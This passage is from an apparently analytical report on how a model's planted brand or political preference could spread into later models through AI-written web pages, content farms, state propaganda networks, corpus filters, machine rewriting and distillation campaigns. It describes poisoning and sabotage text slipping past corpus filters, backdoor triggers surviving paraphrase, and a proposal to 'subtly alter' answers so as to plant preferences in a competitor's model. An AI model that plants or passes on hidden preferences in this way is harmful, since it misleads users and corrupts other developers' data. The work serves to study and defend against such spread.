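It is hard to predict from existing tests which brand a model would favour. In Parikh's tests, the favourite camera brand changed with the wording of the question. Parikh did not have models write whole pages for publication, and a request for a 2,000-word guide with a ranking might produce yet another favourite.

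The seller has already chosen the product when asking for a listing, so a model that prefers Orlick cameras will still write one for a Tavant camera if a Tavant dealer asks. Its preference could show in the adjectives, for example if it calls Orlick's autofocus "superb" and Tavant's "capable", but the sellers determine how many listings each brand gets.

Paid commercial text reaches language models. The firms behind Glassbridge, the pro-China network whose articles Common Crawl failed to capture, also distribute press releases for paying customers. These releases don't need JavaScript, so the crawler can save them. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the name of a company from one such release, the model reliably recalled the company's phone number and web address, so the advertising had evidently passed Meta's filters. However, the test covered contact details rather than opinions, and the customer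 decided what the press release would contain.

### Reviews

Fake reviews pass on even less of a model's preference. A seller who orders a hundred five-star reviews of a Tavant camera has chosen both the product and the verdict, as has a rival who orders a hundred one-star reviews. So has an honest buyer who asks a model to turn a few notes into a readable review. The model's own view matters mainly when someone asks for a review of their new camera without saying whether they like it, so the model has to make up the verdict.

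A detector of AI-written text can't separate honest reviews from fake ones. It might flag an honest review that a model tidied up and miss an invented one that a person typed. A high share of AI-written reviews on a shopping site would therefore be evidence of how people write reviews there, but only weak evidence of fraud or of models' preferences.

Many reviews may never reach a web crawl, because Common Crawl would miss any that a shop loads with JavaScript after the page opens.

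### AI content farms

Content farms are sites that publish large amounts of cheap text to attract visitors. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites and sells the data, had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. To be listed, a site must publish a substantial portion of AI-written content, fail to disclose this clearly, and look to an average reader like the work of human journalists. NewsGuard's public tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), also requires strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. The listed sites cover 16 languages.

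NewsGuard puts the growth at 300 to 500 new sites a month. That rate can't have held all year, because even 300 a month would add 3,600 sites, more than the whole list. Some of the recent acceleration may come from a new automated detector that makes content farms easier to find.

The true number of AI news sites is much higher than NewsGuard's 3,006. The journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 in French alone, as Jordaan (2026) reports in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*. Even this many sites would supply only a small part of a web crawl. NewsGuard's sites tend to publish dozens of articles a day. If each published 36 a day, together they would produce about 3.2 million a month, or 0.16% of the roughly two billion pages that DFRLab gives as the size of a monthly crawl. At the same rate, Manach's 15,000 sites would produce about 0.8%, though a much larger share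 of the pages in French. Detectors find AI-written text on 10% to 24% of crawled pages, so most of it must come from sources other than fake news sites.

Most content farms make their money from advertising, which pays for visits whatever the article says, so their operators have little reason to choose which opinions they publish. The French sites mostly translate or paraphrase articles by real journalists, so the opinions usually come from the original articles rather than the model. A model with a political slant could still change the emphasis as it rewrites them.

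Some articles do make new claims about brands. In October 2025, a content farm called News 24 falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its sponsorship of the Super Bowl over the choice of halftime performer. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. NewsGuard's account leaves open whether the operator or the model invented the story, which matters because a planted preference would come from the model.

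A few people control many of these sites. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the French ones, with an average of at least 25 sites each. An operator who uses the same model and prompt on every site could spread that model's preference across dozens of sites that look independent.

Some operators also buy established sites. Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and turned them into AI-powered content farms, but stopped publishing in September 2026 after an investigation by the magazine Futurism, according to Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*. Other sites may still link to a bought site from when it was a real newspaper, which may help its new pages get into crawls. Pages already crawled stay in the archive after the publisher stops publishing.

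### Who stays open to crawlers

Sites that depend on search traffic have a strong incentive to let crawlers in, while many news publishers now block them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* shows how much this can change a corpus. It sorts state media into editorially independent outlets, such as the BBC, and government-controlled ones, such as RT. Among English pages from state media in FineWeb, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

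The last and steepest part of that rise began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, probably because publishers had opted out of crawling. The number from controlled outlets changed much less. The exact figures depend on how the outlets are classified. The researchers applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, but with the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, so the change matters mainly for subjects that few other sites cover.

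The same could happen to camera reviews. If magazines that test cameras block crawlers and affiliate sites don't, the share of crawled text about cameras that is AI-written will rise even if nobody publishes any more of it.

### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence language models through the web is Pravda, a network of websites that translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, partly with AI tools. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project figure quoted in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network offers a test of whether flooding the web can change what models say, but it can't show whether a model's own leaning spreads, because its operators choose the opinions.

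In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. According to Ridl, a site about Russian politics, the chatbots relayed the claims in 34% of the 450 responses, declined to answer in 18% and debunked the claims in 48%. Only 56 responses linked to a Pravda site.

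Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts, had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and had included in its count some answers that flagged the claims as disinformation. In April 2025 they put each of 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a claim.

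All 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions, such as ones about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, caused the citations, and that there was little evidence of deliberate "grooming" of the models. They added that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western media cover the subject, so it doesn't seem to be targeting such voids.

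However, both explanations could be true, because a network that publishes millions of articles on a wide range of subjects will fill many gaps without targeting them. The sample of 416 answers is also less informative than its size suggests, because the answers are mostly repeated responses to the same 13 prompts.

Three studies from 2026 found very different rates:

- The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).
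- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. They repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of their answers.
- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, put 6,000 automatically generated questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives. The rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

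| Study | Subject of the questions | Answers | Share repeating the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims spread by Pravda | 450 | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, some of them obscure | 416 | 5% |
| Demos | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 256 | 70–71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives and news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |

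The studies differ in what they count as repeating a claim, and GDI's measure is broad because it includes contested claims as well as false ones. The choice of questions probably affects the results more. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier work overstated the problem because it relied on a few questions. Their study gives the best estimate of what an ordinary user would see, but an average over thousands of questions can be low even when the rate is very high on the few subjects where no other sources compete with propaganda.

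A newly released camera also creates a data void. Until the first independent tests appear, a few guides praising it could be most of what a chatbot finds.

### Live search and training

A chatbot can pick up a claim from a web page in training, or by finding the page through a live search and summarising it. A link to a Pravda site in a chatbot's answer is evidence of a live search, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what the model learned in training.

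Search can change a model's answers considerably without changing its weights. In an experiment on territorial disputes, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* gave models articles from one country's state media to use in their answers. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and so meant for foreigners.

Very little text can be enough to influence a chatbot's answers through web search. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, describes a network of sites of unknown origin that targeted key races for the US House of Representatives. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the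 same candidate. So few stories would be very unlikely to change a model through training. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so the choice of search results can prevent this kind of influence.

The 2025 audits could hardly have detected an effect of training on Pravda's text. DFRLab found only 37 articles from the network in Common Crawl in November 2024, and about 40,000 English ones a year later. The chatbots that NewsGuard and Alyukov's team tested in the spring of 2025 had probably learned little about Pravda's claims from Common Crawl, though their developers may have run their own crawlers. Both the low rate that Alyukov and colleagues found and NewsGuard's high rate are therefore weak evidence about whether training on such text does harm.

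DFRLab expects that the archived pages will "almost certainly" skew later models, but it couldn't test this because the training data of the Llama model it used ends in December 2023. Even if all 40,000 pages were in one monthly crawl of two billion, they would make up only one page in 50,000, though they could still influence later models on subjects that almost nobody else writes about.

Text that a chatbot finds through search can also reach training data later. If a travel site's model searches the web, finds a guide praising Orlick and repeats the praise on a new page, that page may end up in the next crawl. People can also spread such text. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles, which developers widely use for training. A corpus builder who blocked every Pravda address would still collect those articles.

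### State media and the answers of commercial models

The evidence for an effect through training is much stronger for China's state media, which have published on a large scale for far longer. Besides the experiment with Llama 2, Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models by giving them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated news. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. This was at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web, so they had probably seen the news in training.

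The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers in pairs, with both translated into one language, and judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. Answers to questions from real users showed the same pattern when a language model did the judging.

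A difference between languages doesn't prove that state media caused it, since Chinese writers might be more favourable to their government even without a script. The Llama experiment partly addresses this objection, because scripted articles changed the model more than either other state-controlled news or random Chinese web pages did. A comparison of 37 countries is also consistent with state media being the cause, because in countries with less press freedom, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

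Messing, one of the paper's authors, repeated the main tests on newer models in 2026. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, and the newer models completed state-media phrases at much higher rates than the older ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favourable to China in both languages. Because this leaning appears in both languages, a comparison between them would understate it, and can't show whether it came from web text or from the developer's post-training.

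Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a great deal on one subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and used mostly in one country. A camera company could meet the first two conditions by having a model write thousands of guides from one template, although filters for duplicate text might remove many of them from the training data. The researchers also found signs that public health agencies influence what models say about vaccination schedules, so the effect doesn't seem to require a state propaganda department. They did not test any commercial brands.

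## What corpus builders remove, keep and rewrite

A fluent guide that recommends Orlick has a reasonable chance of passing from a web crawl into a training corpus, because published filters mostly check a page's form. Many developers also have language models rewrite web pages before training on them, and a biased model could change what those pages recommend.

### Text extraction and simple rules

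Corpus builders first use a program to separate a page's main text from its menus, adverts and code. *AICC* (2025) reports that one such program left 372 billion tokens and another left 317 billion after identical filtering. The body of a buying guide should usually remain after this step, but banner adverts for Orlick will not. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because advertising networks load their content only after a page opens.

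The next filters discard pages that are in the wrong language or break simple rules, such as limits on length, symbols and repetition. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that such rules removed 76% of the pool collected for that model from 104 crawls. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 28.8% of pages with inserted comments passed the simple rules, 40.4% of those passed the language tests, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed a quality-score filter.

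*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the filters behind three public corpora to find out what they respond to: FineWeb, the older C4, and the baseline corpus of the DataComp-LM project (DCLM). It tested them on text that some website owners serve to AI crawlers as sabotage. One service, Poison Fountain, generates fluent technical documentation with deliberate errors. Three people checked a sample of 158 of its texts and found errors in 69.6%. Other tools, called tarpits, trap crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. The table shows how much of each kind of text passed all the filters.

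| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nonsense in well-formed paragraphs | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |

Poison Fountain's text passed more often than the unfiltered pages under two of the three sets of filters, but only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English. If nearly all the pages that passed FineWeb's filters were in English, about 31% of the English pages passed, well above Poison Fountain's 13%. The filters removed most of Poison Fountain's text because too few of its words contained a letter, and removed none of it for its errors. Real documentation failed the letter test even more often.

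Layout strongly affected whether text survived FineWeb's filters. When the researchers removed the full stops from the ends of the nonsense paragraphs, survival fell from 91.9% to 16.4%. Shorter paragraphs cut it to 0.3%. A camera guide written in full paragraphs would probably pass, while one made up mostly of specifications and star ratings might not, whichever brand it recommends.

At least one nonsense page has reached a released corpus. Common Crawl saved 36 pages from one maze during two crawls in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues found one of those pages among the 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls.

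### Duplicates

Corpus builders also remove pages that are nearly identical to others. This filters out copied text well, but not freshly generated text. Of 511 archived pages from the maze, 495 were distinct. Another tarpit, which served a small pool of pages under many addresses, had only 55 distinct documents among 179. An operator who put the same camera guide on 25 sites would therefore lose most of the copies, but would keep most of the guides if a model wrote a new one for each site.

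### Quality scores

Many corpus builders then score each page with a classifier, a small model trained on examples to tell good pages from ordinary ones. The good examples often come from language models. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the good examples for DCLM's classifier were machine-generated instructions and popular Reddit posts that explain things simply, and the ordinary ones were general web text. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a classifier whose 200,000 good examples included 190,000 documents written by the model Mixtral, while all the bad examples came from the web. A classifier trained this way could learn to treat a language model's style as a sign of quality.

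*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tests how much a document's style affects the score classifiers give it for educational quality. The researchers instructed Qwen 2.5 72B to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score rose from about 1.2 out of 5 to between 1.5 and 1.6 on all three classifiers. Around 5–7% of the documents reached a common threshold for inclusion only after the rewrite.

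Part of the problem may be that these classifiers learn to imitate a large language model's scores. On 100 documents, human raters scored an average of 0.77 points lower than the model did. Those documents were chosen because rewriting had changed their scores a great deal, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages. The experiment also tested Wikipedia style rather than AI authorship, so an AI-written guide in a breathless sales tone might not score any higher.

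Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect with DCLM's classifier, which passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English pages. Ordinary AI-written pages almost certainly pass less often than Poison Fountain's. If 30% of English pages are AI-written, as detectors suggest for longer pages, and 42.6% of those passed, they alone would make up 12.8% of all English pages, more than the 11.2% that passed in total.

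Quality filters can also give high scores to false or useless text. Graf and colleagues inserted into a page a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page scored almost 300 times the threshold of the quality filter used for OLMo 3. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA had already begun training a model when it noticed that its classifiers were giving high scores to some translated adverts and everyday conversations.

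Nobody appears to have measured the AI-written share of a corpus before and after filtering. The classifier experiments suggest that quality scoring could raise that share, but simple rules and deduplication may remove enough low-effort pages to offset the increase.

### How often each page counts

Finally, developers decide how many times to train on each part of the corpus. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers started from web pages that NVIDIA had sorted by quality. They repeated the best pages and the machine-rewritten ones several times and left out the large medium-quality group.

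Such choices can magnify a small advantage in quality scores. Suppose models wrote 30% of the pages about cameras, and 20% of those pages reach the top group, compared with 10% of the human-written ones. If a developer trains only on the top group, 46% of the camera pages it uses are synthetic. If the gain is 1.4, all the machine-written pages favour Orlick, and the lasting plant is 5 points, the recurrence would settle near 14 points instead of 8.6.

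### Rewriting web pages on purpose

Good web text is scarce compared with the computing power available to train on it. Developers therefore have a language model rewrite existing pages, for example as encyclopedia articles or lists of questions and answers, and train on the new versions as well. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC is a widely used series of corpora of this kind. For one release, NVIDIA used a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, to rephrase medium-high-quality pages from 110 crawls with five prompts. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

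Other developers then reuse this text. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists the data for one model's annealing, a late stage of pretraining. The data includes about 222 billion tokens of rewritten web pages from Nemotron-CC and about 25 billion tokens from the main high-quality web collection. If the rewriter's text favored Orlick, that preference could reach several companies' models through one dataset.

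Rewriting can also multiply a planted page. Five prompts produce up to five new versions of a guide that recommends Orlick, and deduplication may keep them all if their wording differs enough. The same happens to other pages in the group, so Orlick's share rises only if guides that favour it are more likely to be selected for rewriting.

### How much rewritten text developers use

Three large studies have looked for the best proportion of rewritten text in training data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared prompts, rewriters and source texts. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, fitted a formula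 to small training runs and used it to predict the results of larger ones.

| | Kang and colleagues | Niklaus and colleagues | Roberts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model trained | 3 billion parameters | 6.2 billion | 22 billion |
| Main rewriter | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM2 1.7B | SmolLM2 1.7B |
| Best share of rewritten text | About 30% | 60–80% | 32% at the largest budget |
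| Measure | Error in predicting text | 12 skill benchmarks | Error in predicting text |

The different measures may explain much of the disagreement. Niklaus and colleagues had web pages rewritten as mathematics problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions, and they warn that some of the improvement may come from the resemblance between these formats and their tests. Roberts and colleagues found that the best share depended on the subject, rising to 100% for mathematics and code but levelling off at 32% for a broad mixture of text.

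In experiments by Kang and colleagues, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The web text was unfiltered, so ordinary filtering might have produced some of this gain. Training only on rewritten pages brought no advantage. Models trained only on invented "textbooks", which the rewriter composed from keywords or outlines instead of a source page, did clearly worse.

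Larger rewriters did not reliably help. Kang and colleagues saw no benefit from going beyond about 8 billion parameters, and Niklaus and colleagues found little above 1 billion for most prompts. Rewriting is therefore cheap. Niklaus and colleagues produced a corpus of 486 billion tokens, FinePhrase, in about 14,700 hours of GPU time. Roberts and colleagues approximate the total computing cost as

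6·N·D + 4·N_r·R·D,

where N is the number of parameters in the new model, N_r the number in the rewriter, D the number of training tokens and R the rewritten share. The second term is the cost of reading the source pages and writing the new versions. For a 22-billion-parameter model, a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and a share of 32%, rewriting adds only 1.6% to the cost of training. The low cost makes it likely that developers will keep doing it.

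A rewriter can even learn from the pages it rewrites. Roberts and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens of web text, had them rewrite that text, and trained new models of the same size on both the originals and the rewrites. The new models predicted text better than the best ones trained on the originals alone. If the original pages favoured Orlick, the rewriter could pick up this bias and add it to the rewrites, so the next model would learn it from both versions.

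None of the three studies measured opinions. Kang and colleagues state that checking the generated text for bias was outside their scope, and they studied only one round of training. Models trained on different corpora can also get almost the same scores on skill tests. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares three copies of a model, each given 10 billion tokens of extra training on real web pages, rewritten versions or a mixture of the two. Their average scores were 44.0%, 44.1% and 43.9%. A developer who saw only these averages would have no reason to suspect that the models might recommend different cameras.

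### Whether a rewrite keeps the opinion

Graf and colleagues again ran the closest test of this question. They inserted claims that one brand was better than its competitor into 300 web documents and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in Wikipedia-style English. Another model judged that 65.3% of the documents still contained the claim. Random characters meant to make a model produce gibberish survived in only 1.2%, and the trigger phrase of another attack in 6.7%. Rewriting therefore defends much better against backdoors than against planted preferences.

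The experiment did not test whether the rewriter added a preference of its own. Suppose that the original pages lean towards Orlick by L points and that a fraction c of this lean survives rewriting. If the rewriter adds r points and its versions make up a share R of the training text, the overall lean is

(1 − R)·L + R·(c·L + r).

With L = 5, R = 0.3 and c = 0.65, a neutral rewriter lowers the lean from 5 points to about 4.5. A rewriter that adds 5 points raises it to about 6. One that adds 1.75 points leaves it at 5, so even a weak preference could undo the dilution.

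A rewriter can bias a corpus by omitting one side's claims more often, even if it never invents praise. If it kept 75% of the recommendations for Orlick and 55% of those for Tavant, recommendations that were evenly split before rewriting would be 58% in favour of Orlick afterwards.

Changes of tone are easier to measure, but the results conflict. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that language models increased positive language in argumentative essays by 37–54% and negative language by 24–38%. The models often made critical arguments sound more optimistic. *CLEAR* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 tended to make arguments more neutral. Different prompts and collections of text could explain the conflict. Either change could weaken a harsh review of Orlick, but neither necessarily favours one brand.

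Checks for similarity of meaning may miss changes in sentiment. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) describes many paraphrases that scored as close to the original in meaning even though their sentiment had shifted. In one example, a mostly negative text became slightly positive.

Some developers train rewriters to stay closer to their sources. *RePro* (2025) describes a rewriter trained with separate rewards for quality and faithfulness. In examples from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model drifted from its source into generic advice, while a version trained for faithfulness kept much more of the original content. Such training should also help keep out the rewriter's own opinions, since a rewriter that turns a camera guide into generic advice has room to recommend a brand it favours. But a general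 faithfulness reward might fall very little if the rewriter changed only the brand name and kept the rest of the guide.

### Keeping a model's opinions out

A developer could run an AI-text detector over the corpus and delete what it flags. Suppose models wrote 33% of the English text about cameras, and the detector catches 70% of that text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text. Deleting everything flagged would reduce the machine-written share to about 13%. With a gain of 1.4 and all the machine-written text favouring Orlick, a lasting plant of 5 points would then settle near 6.2 points instead of 9.3.

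That may be optimistic, because detectors can miss text from new models and much of the AI-written text in languages other than English. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that two of three detectors tested on academic writing gave almost the same estimate of how much of a collection was AI-written, whatever the true share was.

Cost is another obstacle. At the rates that He and Govindan report, checking a monthly crawl of two billion pages would cost more than $130 million with Pangram's commercial detector, or about $400,000 with Binoculars. A developer could avoid most of this cost by checking only pages that had passed the other filters. Deleting flagged pages would also remove honest reviews that people wrote themselves and then asked a model to tidy up. The detector would also miss any hidden traces of a preference in the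 text it let through.

Using old text avoids most of these problems. Roberts and colleagues kept only archive files from before 2023, to limit the amount of model-written text in data meant to be natural. Earlier years had little such text. Visokay and colleagues estimate the AI-written share in 2019 at 0.8–4.9% across their groups of sites, and even those figures probably reflect detector errors. But old pages don't cover recent subjects, such as a camera released in 2026.

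Developers could also select text by its source. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, but developers can't tell from a licence whether a model wrote the text. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive crawls to spot newly added comments. They did not test either measure, and neither would work against the travel site, which publishes its own guides.

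Public lists of known sources can have large gaps. Zhang and colleagues recommend using online communities' own disclosures to identify sabotage sites. But 88.5% of the sabotage text they found in Common Crawl came from two sites that appeared in none of the Reddit posts they had collected. They knew of those sites because the developer of one of the tools ran them.

A watermark is a pattern that a provider builds into a model's choice of words, so that anyone with the right key can recognise the output. Corpus builders could use it to remove marked text if the provider had added a watermark and shared a way to detect it. A later model might also learn a faint version of the pattern, which could reveal that it had trained on marked text. This would help to trace the text's route afterwards, but it wouldn't show whether the later model had also picked up a preference for Orlick. Rewriting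 the text with a model that doesn't add a watermark could weaken or erase the pattern.

When developers deliberately rewrite text, using several models to do it may be the easiest precaution. Niklaus and colleagues tested six families of small models, and all six produced better training text than ordinary DCLM pages, with average scores of 14.5 to 16.6 compared with 13.8. Dividing the work equally among four of them would probably reduce the trained model's skill only slightly. If only one of the four favoured Orlick, rewriting would add a quarter as much bias towards Orlick as it would if that model did all the work.

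## Training on another company's model outputs

When a developer trains a new model directly on answers from another company's model, a planted preference can spread much faster than it could through a web crawl. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released a new version of its Claude model, the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that version within 24 hours.

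The preference is also diluted less in these answers than in a web crawl. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 answers from a model that recommends Orlick 70% of the time, and 100 of them are about cameras. The same model wrote all 100, so s and m are both 1 and the dataset has the full 20-point shift. If models with this preference wrote a quarter of the camera text in a web crawl, and the rest was neutral, the crawl would lean towards Orlick by only 5 points. The new model has already learned from human reviews in pretraining, and 100 answers may be too few to outweigh them. But fine-tuning comes late in training, so there are fewer later steps that could weaken the preference.

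### Open distillation

Some developers distil openly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained six smaller models on the output of its reasoning model R1. It built them on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, with names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. X-Coder, an open programming model, was trained on answers that several models, including R1, gave to prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, 2026).

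A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and government records found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments to industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Distillation is legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

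### The accusations of 2026

In a letter to a US House committee in February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives much higher counts for some of them.

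| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These figures overstate the amount of training data. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already collected.

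Three US security agencies made a similar accusation that September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It dates DeepSeek's data collection for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.

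China has both denied the accusations and defended the practice. Its embassy called a similar White House memo in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The same month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

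Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. However, Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical data, and that industry partners saw some of the same activity. The Chinese papers independently confirm the practice, though on a much smaller scale.

Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling this dispute would reveal little about the spread of opinions, because it concerns abilities. Training on millions of programming answers could greatly improve a model without affecting its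 opinions about cameras, while a few thousand answers about cameras could change those opinions with little effect on its abilities.

### Which prompts developers use

Most of the campaigns Anthropic describes targeted programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. Alibaba's requests, for instance, concentrated on software engineering and other long technical tasks. Such prompts seldom involve cameras or politics, so a planted opinion on either would have few chances to appear in the answers. If it didn't appear, it could spread only through hidden traces like those found in experiments on subliminal learning.

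A preference for a piece of software would have many more chances to spread. Answering a programming question often involves choosing a database, a code library or a cloud service, and a developer might keep thousands of answers with the same choice. None of the accounts of these campaigns mentions a test for this.

Some of the data came from ordinary conversations. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its replies, according to Anthropic. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The security agencies list question answering, assistant skills and creative writing among the things DeepSeek extracted, and customer service dialogue among those Alibaba extracted.

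Even a tiny share of such a large collection could cover a narrow subject well. If one in 10,000 of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had asked whether to buy an Orlick or a Tavant, the collection would contain 15,100 answers. A teacher that recommended Orlick 70% of the time and Tavant the rest would have recommended Orlick 6,040 more times than Tavant.

Developers also used Claude to judge answers. DeepSeek had it grade answers against set criteria, and Zhipu had it score and filter training data. These judgements could pass a preference on to a new model. Parikh suspected that this had happened with GPT-4o's ratings.

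Anthropic also found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi. A travel site that thought it was using Kimi could therefore have published Claude's recommendations, and anyone who later traced the site's preferences to Kimi would have identified the wrong model.

One proposed defence could introduce new biases. The security agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. The aim is to protect the teacher's abilities, but a company could use the same method to plant a preference in a competitor's model. If the company mistook an ordinary customer for a distiller, the altered answers could also end up on the web.

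### Models that give the wrong name

*Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models claimed that another company had made them. Five named OpenAI, four named Anthropic and four named DeepSeek, with some naming more than one. The paper suggests that data from these prominent developers dominates the text used for fine-tuning.

Distillation is one explanation, but there are at least three others:

- Web pages contain many chatbot conversations, so a model can learn to introduce itself as ChatGPT in pretraining. This may be why Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese, a case listed in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024).
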